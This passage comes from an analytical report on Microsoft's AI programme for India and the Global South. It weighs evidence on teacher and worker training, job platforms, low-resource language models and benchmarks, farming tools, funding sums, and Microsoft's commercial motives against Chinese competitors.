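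The final paper, which Martín De Simone and colleagues published in May 2025, supports the finding but also shows its limits. Pupils chosen at random from those who could join gained 0.31 standard deviations on a test that combined English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, and 0.23 on English alone. The comparison group had no after-school lessons, so the trial can't separate the effect of AI from that of extra teaching time. The "two years" figure is so large partly because pupils in these schools normally learn very little in a year.

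The Nigerian result is encouraging for a programme that trains teachers first, because teachers guided the sessions. But the trial tested a structured, supervised course with set tasks, and a teacher in India who has earned an AI credential may never run a similar course.

In 2025, Microsoft researchers and their partners reported on Shiksha copilot, an AI tool that helps teachers at government schools in the Indian state of Karnataka plan lessons in English and Kannada. The study involved 1,043 teachers, who spent less time on planning, felt less stress and moved towards lessons with more activities. However, staff shortages and paperwork limited how far their teaching changed. The study relied on usage data, surveys and interviews, and did not test whether pupils learned more.

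Ordinary teacher training has a mixed record, and there is little reason to expect AI training to avoid the same problems. In China, Prashant Loyalka and colleagues evaluated a national training programme with 600 mathematics teachers and found no effect on teaching or pupils' results after a year. In a trial covering 180 South African schools, Jacobus Cilliers and colleagues compared coaches who visited classrooms with coaches who worked through tablets and phone calls. After three years, visits had raised pupils' spoken English by 0.31 standard deviations and their reading by 0.13. Remote coaching had raised spoken English by 0.12 and had not improved reading.

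Remote training is far cheaper, so it could still be better value for a country with ten million teachers. But the South African result suggests that Microsoft's academies and local ambassadors, who can follow up in person, may matter more than its online modules. Microsoft plans academies and ambassadors for only 25,000 institutions.

#### Workers

For workers, the closest parallel to the micro-degree is a trial in Nigeria, where Kevin Croke and colleagues studied a government programme that trained university graduates in five cities for jobs in information technology. Two years later, those who had been offered a place were 26% more likely to work in that industry but no more likely to be employed. Helping people change sector may still be worthwhile.

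Displaying a certificate can help people who have completed training find a new job. Susan Athey and Emil Palikot ran an experiment with more than 800,000 people, mostly in developing countries, who had completed technology or business courses on the online platform Coursera. They encouraged a random group to display their certificates on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. In a follow-up of about 40,000 people a year later, that group was 6% more likely to report a new job. Because the increase is relative to a fairly low rate, it amounts to fewer than six extra jobs per 100 people, but the intervention cost almost nothing. The result favours requiring credentials, as Microsoft's worldwide goal does, over the looser wording of its Indian goal.

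### The labour ministry's job platforms

As well as offering training, Microsoft is trying to reach Indian workers through two of the labour ministry's websites. It announced in December 2025 that it was adding AI to e-Shram, a register of informal workers that connects them to 18 welfare schemes, and to the National Career Service, which matches job seekers with employers. The new features include support for more languages, automatically generated CVs, job matching, forecasts of which skills employers will want, and suggestions for moving into formal work.

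Microsoft says the project will benefit more than 310 million informal workers, about half of India's workforce and more than 50 times the number of people it trained in 2025. But that figure is close to the number of people on the register, many of whom may never look for a job there. In its announcement, Microsoft says both that it is working to add the AI features and that the sites "now offer" them, so it is unclear how much was ready in December. If even 5% of the workers used the features, that would be 15.5 million people, more than Microsoft still has to train by 2030.

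The announcement also credits e-Shram with helping to raise the share of Indians with social protection from 24% in 2019 to 64% in 2025. The AI features can't have contributed much, since the rise came before Microsoft announced them.

Better matching doesn't necessarily put more people in work. Erin Kelley, Christopher Ksoll and Jeremy Magruder signed up a random group of Indian vocational graduates to a job portal and found that the group worked less in the short run than other graduates. Those signed up seem to have turned down ordinary jobs while waiting for better offers from the portal. A system that gave people a realistic idea of the jobs available might avoid this, so accurate matching matters more than the number of workers registered. The ministry could measure success by counting the people who find a job through the sites and still have it six months later.

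### Progress since February 2026

The 5.6 million from November 2025 appears to be Microsoft's latest public total for India. Nadella reaffirmed the company's commitment to skills in India at a technology forum in Seattle in September 2026, according to Open Magazine's *Satya Nadella Backs India’s AI Potential*. Microsoft's *digital skills* blog page lists three posts from October, but none has India in its title. The total needs to reach about 8.5 million by the end of 2026 to be on course for 20 million, and it has already passed 12 million if Microsoft kept up its 2025 pace.

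The clearest new activity is a 60-day programme for small businesses, which Microsoft runs with the Indian nonprofit Samhita–Collective Good Foundation. Business Today's *Microsoft to help 3,000 Indian MSMEs adopt AI in 60 days* (20 November 2026) reported that it covers 3,000 firms in Andhra Pradesh, Karnataka, Maharashtra and the Delhi region. About 6,000 people are taking part, fewer than the nearly 8,000 new trainees the Indian goal requires every day. The programme could still do more good per person than a short online course, because it works with firms for two months on problems they actually have.

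The partners have also released a multilingual chatbot to help owners after the course, and they plan to turn the participants' experience into a national guide. Makhana Mornings' *Microsoft’s small-business AI programme adds a chatbot for after training* (2026) points out that the announcement includes no timetable for a wider release or figure for how many firms use the chatbot.

An experiment in Kenya suggests that the chatbot needs careful testing. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave a random half of 640 small-business owners an AI adviser on WhatsApp and found no average effect on their results. Owners whose businesses had been doing well improved by just over 15%, while struggling owners did about 8% worse. The struggling owners seem to have asked for help with harder problems, where general advice was little use. Microsoft's programme combines the chatbot with training, which might help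 weaker firms tell good advice from bad. Its 3,000 firms would be enough to test this if the partners compared them with similar firms outside the programme.

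## What does the programme do for languages other than English and for local needs such as farming?

So far the third and fourth parts of the programme have produced mainly datasets, tests and research models. Smith and Crampton describe about a dozen projects but report no change in harvests, incomes or water use from any of them. The work still matters because more computing power doesn't help a farmer if AI doesn't work in their language, and a few hundred hours of recorded speech can greatly improve AI in that language.

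### Why AI works less well in some languages

The main reason is a shortage of data. AI models learn a language from text and recordings, and most of what is online is in a few languages. English makes up more than 40% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. Hindi makes up about 0.2%, although some 600 million people speak it, and Swahili makes up far less. Researchers call a language with little digital text or speech "low-resource". The shortage affects speech recognition most, because developers need recordings with accurate transcripts, which people usually have to make by hand.

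The way models split up text adds to the problem. They process it in small pieces called tokens, and the program that does the splitting learns common letter sequences mostly from English, so it may keep an English word whole but break a Gujarati word into many fragments. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in May 2024, it compared how its old and new systems split the same short greeting. The old one used 27 tokens in English, 90 in Hindi and 145 in Gujarati. Developers pay by the token, so the Gujarati greeting cost more than five times as much as the English one. The new system used 24, 31 and 33. None of OpenAI's 20 example languages came from sub-Saharan Africa.

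Developers also find it hard to fix problems that they don't measure. Many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one test, according to Tech Policy Press' *A multilingual paradigm for AI created by all for all*. Many tests are translations from English, so a test in Hindi may cover American law but not Indian farm subsidies. EPFL's *Beyond translation* gives the example of a chatbot that answers a question about local traffic rules in fluent Greek but applies British law. A test of grammar and vocabulary would miss that mistake.

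### How far has the gap closed?

In some widely spoken languages, the best models now answer exam questions about as well as they do in English. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in dozens of subjects, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 70% in English and 50% in Japanese in 2023. A year later, GPT-4o scored 89% in English and 80% in Japanese. On a harder version of the test, GPT-5 scored 85% in English and 87% in Japanese, according to Microsoft's May diffusion report.

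That report also follows the average score for 14 languages other than English. Only two of them, Swahili and Yoruba, come from sub-Saharan Africa, so the average can rise while African languages lag behind. OpenAI's results for GPT-5, which it released in August 2025, show the differences within the group:

| Language | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Spanish | 91% |
| Hindi | 90% |
| Bengali | 89% |
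| Swahili | 88% |
| Yoruba | 81% |

GPT-5 made about twice as many mistakes in Yoruba as in Spanish on the same test. The comparison is fair because professionals translated the same questions into each language. Newer models probably score higher. Yoruba has more than 40 million speakers and a fairly large amount of text for an African language. The test doesn't include most of Africa's roughly 2,000 languages.

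Even Hindi may be further behind English than the table suggests. *BhashaBench V1* (2025) uses Indian exam questions on farming and other subjects, and the models it covers did better in English than in Hindi. Translated American exam questions are evidently easier for models than Indian exam questions on topics such as crop disease.

### LINGUA Africa

LINGUA Africa, the $5.5 million open call, pays for the data that African languages lack. The Masakhane African Languages Hub, which grew out of a network of African researchers, leads it with Microsoft's AI for Good Lab and the Gates Foundation. Google's charitable arm later joined as a partner, and the British government has also supported it.

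The organisers chose 26 projects from more than 800 applications and announced them in Lagos in August, as Brittle Paper's *Masakhane names 26 grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026) reported. Only about 3% of applicants succeeded, so lack of money seems to hold this field back more than lack of ideas. The projects cover more than 50 languages, dialects and sign languages with over 500 million speakers, according to Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call*. Organisations based in Africa lead 21 of the 26.

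At least ten of the projects deal with health, and four explicitly with farming:

- The Alliance for a Green Revolution in Africa is working on AI for small farmers in Malawi who speak Chichewa and Tumbuka.
- AntuGrow, a Kenyan company, is building a spoken adviser on farming and credit in six languages.
- The Nyanja Health Research Institute in Malawi is creating a Chichewa voice service for both health and farming.
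- Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi is developing a farm adviser in ten African languages that works with pictures as well as text.

Other projects are more basic. Arusha Technical College is collecting the first large dataset of Tanzanian Sign Language, and Nigeria's HausaNLP is adapting speech models to four dialects of Hausa. The technology company Ushahidi is working on Tjwao, a Zimbabwean language with very few fluent speakers left. Such a project can preserve a language, but it will hardly change how many people use AI.

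It is unclear how much of the $5.5 million is cash. HapaKenya's *Masakhane launches LINGUA Africa to fund African language AI* (2026) put the grants at $50,000 to $250,000 each, with up to $400,000 in credits for Microsoft's and Google's cloud services. If all 26 winners received cash, they would get between $1.3 million and $6.5 million in total. But some get only computing, according to the Masakhane African Languages Hub's *Announcement successful applicants*, and the list of winners gives no amounts. TechBuild.Africa's *Microsoft, Partners Announce $1 Million+ ‘LINGUA Africa Open Call’ Program* gave a much lower figure in its headline, and cloud credits might explain the difference.

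Smith and Crampton say LINGUA Africa builds on an earlier Microsoft funding call, LINGUA Europe, which showed that paying for language data and models together with local communities "can materially improve AI performance". Microsoft can't have learned this from the European projects, because they had at most a few weeks to produce results before the New Delhi summit. The company opened the call in September 2025 and named the winners early in 2026, according to Slator's *Microsoft’s AI for Good Lab Announces LINGUA Awardees*. The claim is still plausible, and its best support is Microsoft's speech research in Kenya.

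### Speech recognition in African languages

Microsoft's research lab in Nairobi has developed speech recognition models called Paza for Swahili, Dholuo, Kalenjin, Kikuyu, Maasai and Somali. The researchers trained three existing models, one each from Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, on additional recordings in the six languages. They asked farmers to try early Kikuyu and Swahili versions on phones, according to Microsoft Research's *Paza*. The farmers pointed out which mistakes bothered them most, and the team used their comments in further training.

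The lab also runs PazaBench, a public ranking of speech models. It began with 39 African languages and had grown to 61 by August 2026, according to Microsoft Research's *PazaBench Leaderboard*. Smith and Crampton call it the first speech recognition leaderboard. That claim is doubtful even if limited to low-resource languages, because another group published SimbaBench in 2025 with a ranking for 61 African languages. PazaBench adds a comparison of speed and accuracy across model types.

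Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues (2026), in *PazaBench*, report results for 52 models on almost 200,000 recordings in the original 39 languages. The usual measure is the word error rate:

*word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken*

The word error rate can exceed 100% if a model inserts enough words that were not spoken. The character error rate counts errors in letters instead. It is often more informative for languages that build long words from many parts, because one wrong letter makes the whole word count as an error. The table gives each model's median across the languages. A speed of 10 means the model transcribes ten minutes of speech in one minute.

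| Model | Character errors | Word errors | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's largest Omnilingual model | 9% | 34% | 7.5 |
| Meta's smallest Omnilingual model | 16% | 54% | 639 |
| Microsoft's Phi-4, Paza version | 46% | 96% | 40 |
| Microsoft's Phi-4, original | 85% | 123% | 27 |
| OpenAI's Whisper turbo, Paza version | 62% | 96% | 62 |
| OpenAI's Whisper turbo, original | 74% | 97% | 162 |

Phi-4 led a mainly English ranking in February 2025 with a word error rate of 6.14%, according to Microsoft's *Phi-4-multimodal-instruct*. The recordings differ, but that could not explain a jump from 6% to 123%, so a model that works very well in English can be useless in a typical African language. Even the best model gets about one word in three wrong, but only 9% of letters, so a reader could often guess the meaning.

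Meta made the 11 models with the fewest character errors, and no other company's model had an error rate below 46%. Meta trained its models on more than a thousand languages, which seems to matter far more than a model's size or design. Its smallest Omnilingual model makes far fewer mistakes than much larger models from Microsoft and OpenAI. It can transcribe an hour of speech in about six seconds on a powerful chip, while Meta's largest takes eight minutes. For a cheap phone service, the small model may well be the better choice.

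#### How good are the Paza models?

The table puts the Paza models at a disadvantage, because Microsoft trained them for only six of the 39 languages. Microsoft's *Paza* reports that they outperform the previous best systems in those six. But the researchers took some of the training recordings from the same collections as the test recordings. Although they kept the two sets separate, a model still benefits from training on similar speakers, topics and microphones.

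In Microsoft's own research, making 20% of the training data similar to the test recordings cut character errors by up to 83% for one type of model. A Kenyan farmer talking outdoors, with background noise from wind and animals, may sound quite unlike both the training data and the test recordings. Muchai and colleagues did not test how accurate the models are with noisy recordings, or with speakers who switch languages mid-sentence, as many Kenyans do.

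Microsoft doesn't present the models as ready for farmers. The model card for the Paza version of Whisper, which the hosting company FriendliAI reproduces, advises against real-world use "without further testing and development". It also says accuracy in each language depends strongly on the amount of training data.

Microsoft's most useful finding may be that accuracy in a language improves little after the first 150 to 300 hours of transcribed speech. A university could collect that much in a year or two, and it is far less than the hundreds of thousands of hours used to train the best English systems.

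Local developers can also outperform global companies. The Mainstream (2026) reported that a model from the Indian start-up Sarvam AI came first or second in most of the 15 languages on Voice of India, a test with nearly 2,000 speakers per language. Google's models came close, while several other global models made more errors.

### Tests that local people write

Two projects replace translated tests with ones that people in each country write. Samiksha checks whether AI answers are useful to ordinary Indians, and AILuminate checks whether answers are safe.

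#### Samiksha

Microsoft Research India runs Samiksha with Karya, an Indian company that pays people for data work, and the Collective Intelligence Project, an American nonprofit. They first ask charities what people want to know. Native speakers then write questions on those topics, several AI models answer them, and native speakers rate the answers. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, which was on health. One sample question, which a translated American exam would not include, was whether someone with low blood pressure could fast for the Hindu festival of Shivratri.

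The pilot used 810 questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. People rated Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, slightly above Sarvam-M, a model made for Indian languages, and well above Meta's Llama 3.1. Developers have since replaced all three, so the ranking no longer matters much.

A more lasting finding is that AI judges' scores were a poor guide to people's. Many developers ask one AI model to grade another because grading thousands of answers by hand is slow. In the pilot, two AI judges gave almost everything high marks, and their scores had a correlation of only about 0.13 with people's, compared with 0.40 with each other's. Some of the mismatch may be ordinary disagreement between people. But a developer who relied on AI judges alone could easily believe that a chatbot worked well in Malayalam when its users thought otherwise.

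People's ratings have a weakness too, because the raters judged accuracy by whether an answer seemed trustworthy, and most people can't tell whether medical advice is correct. A fluent answer with the wrong dose might score well. The full study adds expert reviews, which should catch some of these errors.

That study, *Samiksha* (Bhat, Hamna and colleagues), covers 17 models, more than 23,000 questions and 150,000 human ratings, in ten Indian languages and English. The questions deal with health, law, education and finance. A month before the summit, the Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* had mentioned six subject areas, with farming as an example of one, but the study does not cover it. That is a pity, because Microsoft intends its own language tools mainly for advising farmers.

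Samiksha can't easily show which language is furthest behind, because people wrote different questions in each. OpenAI gives the same warning about its own Indian test in *Introducing IndQA*. The scores are better for comparing models within one language or tracking a model's progress over time.

#### AILuminate

AILuminate is a safety test from MLCommons, an industry group that develops common measurements for AI. The existing version gives models written prompts in 12 hazard categories and checks whether the answers are acceptable. It covers English, French and, to a limited extent, Chinese. Microsoft's Hiwot Tesfaye and two researchers from Google DeepMind lead the work to extend it to Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Japanese and Korean, according to MLCommons' *Expanding AILuminate*.

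The pilot has more than 7,000 prompts, each with a picture and text. Someone might photograph an unfamiliar bottle in a shop and ask whether they can drink it. The answer depends on whether the bottle holds a local drink, a syrup that needs diluting or a cleaning fluid, and models are better at recognising products from rich countries. Other prompts concern manners, such as one from Singapore in which a user asks about giving a clock to a retiring Chinese colleague. A good answer warns that in Chinese "giving a clock" sounds like a phrase for attending a funeral.

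Partners in India, Singapore, South Korea and Japan write the prompts for AILuminate and decide what a good answer is. This gives them real influence over the test, but three of the four countries are rich, and Japan and South Korea belong to the Global North. *The Performance and Representation Gap* (MLCommons, 2026) describes plans that extend to at least six regions in East and South Asia but none in Africa or Latin America. In the Global South, AILuminate therefore mainly covers India.

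MLCommons presented early findings in New Delhi and planned to release a paper and part of the dataset in June 2026. Its two descriptions of the work give no model scores, so they don't show how much less safe the answers are in Hindi than in English.

### Adapted models and AI labels

The AI for Good Lab has also developed a repeatable method for adapting open models to low-resource languages, and tried it on Chichewa, Inuktitut and Māori. Anyone can download and modify open models. Developers usually adapt them by training them further on text in the new language and then on sample questions and answers, some of which may be translations. The main danger is that the models lose some of what they learned earlier, so developers often mix in some English.

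Smith and Crampton report "measurable gains" for the three languages but not how large they were. Only Chichewa, spoken mainly in Malawi and neighbouring countries, belongs to the Global South, since Inuktitut is a language of Canada and Māori of New Zealand. The method should carry over to other languages, and it suits governments that want a model they can run themselves. The lab in Nairobi has also used its experience with speech to write a guide for other developers, and Microsoft has produced a second guide, Vibhasha, for multilingual and multicultural AI.

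The remaining language project deals with labels for AI-generated pictures, sound and video. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which Microsoft belongs to, sets a standard for attaching a signed record to a file. The record lists which program made the file and who changed it, and the signature makes any tampering detectable. Microsoft is helping to add several Indian languages to the standard and to the advice on how apps should display the record. In February 2026 this support was still "forthcoming".

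Smith and Crampton expect the change to help hundreds of millions more Indians recognise synthetic media. That seems optimistic. A translated label helps only if the program that made the file attached a record and every app that passed the file on kept and showed that record. Many messaging apps remove the record when they compress a picture, and a screenshot also loses it. Someone who wants to deceive voters will use a tool that adds no record. Labels in Hindi or Tamil are better than labels in English, but missing records are a bigger obstacle than language.

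### What is Microsoft doing for farmers?

Two of the farming projects in the fourth part of the programme use satellites to inform officials, and another advises farmers directly.

#### Food security in Kenya

In February Microsoft announced a system that will combine AI with satellite data to give early information about food supplies, first in Kenya and later elsewhere in sub-Saharan Africa. Its partners are the Kenyan government, the East Africa Grain Council, the UN's food and development agencies, and NASA Harvest, the space agency's food and farming programme. Inbal Becker-Reshef, who manages Microsoft's AI for Good Lab, used to direct NASA Harvest.

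Systems of this kind usually map where each crop is growing, compare its greenness with earlier years and estimate the harvest weeks before it comes in. A government that expects a poor maize crop can then order imports before prices rise. This monitoring is difficult in Kenya because many fields are smaller than a football pitch, farmers often grow maize and beans together, and clouds hide the ground in the rainy season.

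Smith and Crampton give no budget, start date or target for accuracy. The main users would be officials, aid agencies and grain traders, so farmers would benefit only if those users acted on the information. Forecasts can also help farmers directly. In the Indian state of Telangana, Fiona Burlig and colleagues gave farmers in randomly chosen villages a forecast of when the monsoon would begin. Farmers who learned it would come later than they expected planted less land, and those who learned it would come earlier spent more on their crops.

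#### Rice in Punjab

Farmers in Punjab pump so much groundwater for rice that the water table is falling by about 40 centimetres a year. They can use less water by sowing seed directly in the field instead of transplanting seedlings into standing water, or by letting the field dry out between waterings. According to Smith and Crampton, the shortage prompted 150,000 farmers to adopt such methods. Microsoft and The Nature Conservancy, an American environmental group, built a system that tracks this change from space, but the system did not cause it.

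Ando Shah and colleagues described the method in 2025. It uses only radar images from Sentinel-1, a European satellite, because radar passes through the monsoon clouds. The researchers trained a model on about 1,400 fields where they knew what the farmer had done, then applied it to about three million fields across the state. The model scored 0.80 for sowing and 0.74 for watering on a scale where 1 is perfect. A score of 0.80 could mean that the model found 80 of 100 directly sown fields and wrongly flagged 20 others.

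The watering result is weaker than it looks. The satellite passed over only every 12 days, which is not often enough to show a field drying out and filling again. The model relied mainly on planting dates, which happened to differ between farmers who used the watering method and those who did not. If planting habits changed, the model could make errors without anyone noticing.

Its ranking of districts matched government estimates fairly well, with a correlation of 0.69, so officials could use the map to decide where to send trainers. It could also help inspectors choose which fields to visit, but it is not accurate enough for deciding which farmers should receive the 1,500 rupees an acre that Punjab pays for direct sowing. Smith and Crampton say the system lets policymakers track adoption and target their efforts, but they don't name a decision anyone has made with it.

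Even if more farmers use the methods, they may not pump less water. In Bangladesh, Ujjayant Chakravorty, Manzoor Dar and Kyle Emerick ran trials of a simple pipe that shows farmers when a field needs water. The pipe saved water and raised profits where farmers paid for the amount they used, but did neither where they paid a fixed fee for the season. Punjab gives farmers free electricity for their pumps, so they have little reason to save water even if they know how. To find out whether the groundwater is recovering, the state has to measure wells and pumping as well as fields.

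#### Project Gecko

Project Gecko is meant to give farmers in East Africa and South Asia advice in their own language. Microsoft Research develops it with Digital Green, a nonprofit that began at Microsoft's Indian lab and has spent years filming farmers explaining their methods to others. The project produced the Paza speech models.

A farmer asks a question aloud, and speech recognition turns it into text. A program called the Multimodal Critical Thinking Agent then searches Digital Green's material for an answer. It can work through large collections of video, according to Microsoft Research's *News and awards*, and uses the pictures as well as the words, which helps when a video shows how deep to plant a seed without anyone saying it. The farmer can then watch someone from a similar village do the job, which is especially helpful for people who can't read well.

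Each step depends on the one before. If the speech model transcribes the name of a pest incorrectly, the agent may find a video about the wrong pest. The farmer might notice the mistake from the pictures, which is an advantage over a purely spoken answer.

#### Do such tools help farmers?

Smith and Crampton offer no results for Gecko's users, so the best guide is research on older services. In a 2019 review, Raissa Fabregas, Michael Kremer and Frank Schilbach combined the results of trials that gave farmers digital advice, mostly by phone. They estimated that the advice raised yields by about 4% and the odds that farmers used the recommended products by 22%. For a farmer with a maize harvest worth $500, 4% is $20 a season. That gain is modest, but it would easily cover the low cost of the messages.

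Results from individual trials are less consistent. Shawn Cole and Nilesh Fernando studied a telephone service that let cotton farmers in Gujarat ask agronomists questions and hear their answers. Farmers trusted the service and followed its advice on what to buy, but Cole and Fernando found no systematic gain in yields or profits. In Ethiopia, Gashaw Abate and colleagues tested Digital Green's videos, which government advisers showed to groups of farmers. The videos reached more people than ordinary advice did, and farmers learned more and adopted more of the methods.

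An AI adviser could do better than these services because it can answer each farmer's own question at any hour, without anyone paying an agronomist for every call. But it could also do worse if it confidently recommends the wrong dose of a pesticide, and the mixed results for the AI business adviser in Kenya are a reason for caution. Digital Green already works with many groups of farmers, so it could offer the tool to some groups first and compare their harvests with those of the rest.

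### How do the sums compare?

Microsoft was one of 60 organisations that promised on 21 September 2026 to work towards AI that an estimated 3.4 billion more people can use "in their own language and voice" within five years. The Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) also lists Google, Amazon, Anthropic, Masakhane, Karya and the World Bank.

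The agreement doesn't commit Microsoft to any particular sum or task. Members contribute according to their abilities and will spend the next year working out how to organise themselves. The Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language* calls for open data and for tests that model makers actually use, but sets no minimum quality, so on a generous reading a speech model that gets a third of the words wrong would count as a usable tool.

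Six days earlier, the Gates Foundation had promised $1 billion for AI over two years (Pollard, 2026, *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality as foundation pledges $1B*, Associated Press). About $400 million each will go to health and education, and about $100 million each to languages and farming.

| Commitment | Amount | Compared with $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| LINGUA Africa, all funders | $5.5 million | 0.01% |
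| Gates Foundation, languages | About $100 million | 0.2% |
| Gates Foundation, farming | About $100 million | 0.2% |
| Gates Foundation, all AI work | $1 billion | 2% |
| September language agreement | No stated sum | – |

The foundation's language funding alone is about 18 times the size of LINGUA Africa, a $5.5 million funding call. The foundation also helps pay for LINGUA Africa, so Microsoft's share must be less than $5.5 million. These figures leave out the researchers in Nairobi and Bengaluru, whose salaries Microsoft doesn't publish. But even if the company spent ten times the LINGUA total on languages and farming every year, it would spend $220 million over four years, or 0.4% of the $50 billion. Mark Suzman, who runs the foundation, has called its own $1 billion a "tiny proportion" of what technology companies spend on their commercial products.

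Language data are cheap, so a small budget can have more than a small effect. African Next Voices, a project whose recordings Microsoft used to train and test the Paza models, collected about 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages with a $2.2 million grant from the Gates Foundation, or about $240 an hour. Microsoft's models improve little after 300 hours of speech in a language. At this price, 300 hours would cost about $73,000 per language, and $5.5 million would be enough for 75 languages.

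Recording 300 hours in each of Africa's roughly 2,000 languages would cost about $150 million, or 0.3% of the $50 billion. The actual cost would be higher, because few people can write accurate transcripts in small languages, and some languages have too few speakers for 300 hours of varied speech. But even at five times that cost, the recordings would take less money than Microsoft spends on data centres for the Global South in five weeks. Speech recognition is only the first step towards a chatbot that can answer questions about local crops and laws.

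## Why is Microsoft doing this, and what have its rivals pledged?

About four-fifths of the money goes to data centres, so the reasons for building them explain most of the programme. Microsoft builds them mainly where it expects to sell cloud services. Its executives also want American companies to win users in developing countries before Chinese companies do. The company's stated aim of spreading opportunity explains its grants and language projects better than it explains where the company builds data centres.

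Amazon, Google and two Indian conglomerates have also promised large sums, mostly for India.

### What does Microsoft stand to gain?

Demand for cloud services is the best-documented reason. Azure brought in $33.2 billion worldwide in the quarter to September 2026, 48% more than a year earlier, according to Bishop's *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations* (2026). Almost half of Microsoft's revenue in fiscal 2025 came from outside the United States, according to its annual report, which gives no figure for India or the Global South.

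The evidence for India is vaguer. In Business Standard's *India set for major data centre push in 5-6 years* (2026), Puneet Chandok, who runs Microsoft's business in India and South Asia, said Azure and Copilot had seen double-digit growth there over the previous two years. That could mean 10% or 90%, so Azure may be growing more slowly in India than in the rest of the world.

Chandok expects more than 70% of India's data centre capacity to be built in the next five or six years. Other figures support this. India has about 1,575 megawatts of capacity, according to government figures in EconoTimes' *India Could Gain From U.S. AI Spending Cooldown, Mittal Says* (2026), and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) expects 6,000 to 8,000 megawatts by 2030. Roughly three-quarters of the 2030 total has yet to be built, and a company that waits may lose the best sites and grid connections to rivals.

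#### Data laws

Indian law gives some customers a reason to want local data centres. Since 2018 the central bank has required companies to store payment data in India. But the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, which companies must comply with by May 2027, lets them send other personal data abroad unless the government restricts it. The government can also order large data holders to keep certain kinds of personal data in India.

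Chandok told Business Standard that Indian companies were catching up ahead of the deadline and that Microsoft's job was to give them tools "in a sovereign, secure way". The act doesn't require most of them to use an Indian data centre, but a cautious hospital or insurer may choose one in case the rules tighten.

#### Early loyalty

Cloud customers seldom change supplier, because they would have to move their data, rewrite software and retrain staff. A country that standardises on Microsoft's AI platform will therefore probably keep relying on it. Smith made the same prediction about countries that standardise on China's platform in his January 2025 article *The Golden Opportunity for American AI*.

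India's 24 million developers on GitHub are valuable for this reason. Smith and Crampton say their number has grown by more than 26% a year since 2020, and recently by more than 36%. India also has the second-most users of GitHub Education, which gives students free tools.

Subscriptions alone wouldn't justify the investment. If one Indian developer in 20 paid $10 a month for a coding assistant, Microsoft would earn $144 million a year, about 3% of what it plans to spend in India annually. It could earn far more from the companies those developers start or work for, which may rent computing power from Azure for years.

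#### Land, labour and power

Lower costs probably matter less than demand. BCG credits India with a "power advantage", and land and construction workers are cheaper there than in the United States. But about three-quarters of Microsoft's capital expenditure goes on short-lived equipment, mainly chips, which are no cheaper in India. If land and buildings cost 40% less, the total would fall by only about 10%. Cheap labour is a better reason to hire software engineers in India than to build data centres there, because data centres need few staff once they are running.

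India could still become a base for serving other countries. Chandok calls the new Hyderabad region a strategic hub for Asia and the Global South.

### Is China winning users in developing countries?

In January 2026 Smith warned that Chinese companies were using subsidies to undercut American ones in developing countries. He told the Financial Times that China now had more than one competitive open-source model, as Criddle reported in *Microsoft warns that China is winning AI race outside the west* (2026). A month later, at the New Delhi summit, he told CNBC that American companies should "worry a little bit" about Chinese subsidies, according to Invezz's *Microsoft's Brad Smith sounds alarm on China's state-backed AI push* (2026).

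Smith compared AI with telecommunications, where state support helped Huawei and ZTE expand abroad. Some American equipment makers disappeared, and Ericsson and Nokia had to defend their markets. He noted that Huawei and Alibaba already run data centres worldwide, which China could easily subsidise. TechRadar's *I do think we always have to think about, maybe even worry* lists a national AI fund and energy vouchers among China's existing support for its companies.

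#### Where people use DeepSeek

Smith's main evidence is Microsoft's estimate of DeepSeek's share of AI use in each country. The figures come from Microsoft's January 2026 diffusion report and press accounts of the same research.

| Country | DeepSeek's share |
|---|---|
| China | 89% |
| Belarus | 56% |
| Cuba | 49% |
| Russia | 43% |
| Iran | About 25% |
| Syria | About 23% |
| Ethiopia | 18%, or between 11% and 14% |
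| Zimbabwe | 17%, or between 11% and 14% |

The higher figures for Ethiopia and Zimbabwe are Criddle's, and the lower ones appear in a news report republished by LexisNexis (2026).

DeepSeek's largest shares are in countries where American services are restricted or unavailable, so they are weak evidence about competition on price. Africa is a better test, but DeepSeek still has few users there. Microsoft estimates that 6.4% of working-age people in Ethiopia use AI, so even an 18% share would mean that DeepSeek reached only about 1% of the country's working-age population.

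The estimates could also be too low. Microsoft's usage data come from Windows computers, while in many places DeepSeek is the default chatbot on phones made by Huawei and other Chinese companies. Bright Simons of IMANI, a Ghanaian think tank, told the Financial Times that there was no "scientifically rigorous way" to establish whether DeepSeek was pulling ahead in Africa.

#### Why free models appeal

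A $20-a-month chatbot subscription costs $240 a year, about a tenth of India's output per person, and people in many African countries earn less. DeepSeek's chatbot is free and doesn't require a credit card. Its models are open-weight, so anyone can download them. Microsoft also says that Huawei and other partners promoted DeepSeek in Africa and built it into telecom services.

A university or start-up can adapt such a model to a local language without asking DeepSeek for permission or paying for each request. It still has to buy or rent chips, so running the model isn't free. Simons said Africans often had to choose between Meta's Llama and Chinese models because they couldn't afford the alternatives. Some also use African models such as InkubaLM.

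American companies can compete on price without state subsidies. In late 2025 OpenAI offered Indians a free year of its cheapest paid plan, and Google gave customers of the mobile network Jio 18 free months of its paid AI service. These companies can afford to lose money for a while to gain users. Smith accuses Chinese companies of using public money to do much the same.

Microsoft can even profit from DeepSeek's popularity. It has offered DeepSeek's models on Azure since January 2025, so an African company that uses them through Azure pays Microsoft for the computing. Microsoft loses business when the company uses DeepSeek's own service or Huawei's cloud instead.

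Smith gave no estimate of the subsidies, so it is hard to tell how much of DeepSeek's low price they explain. Guo and Xu argue in *Why China can’t win the AI-led industrial revolution* (2026) that a cycle of weak demand, overcapacity and falling prices in China could hold its companies back. But companies with too few customers at home have a strong reason to sell cheaply abroad, so these problems might make Chinese competition tougher for Microsoft in the short run.

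#### Smith's case for public finance

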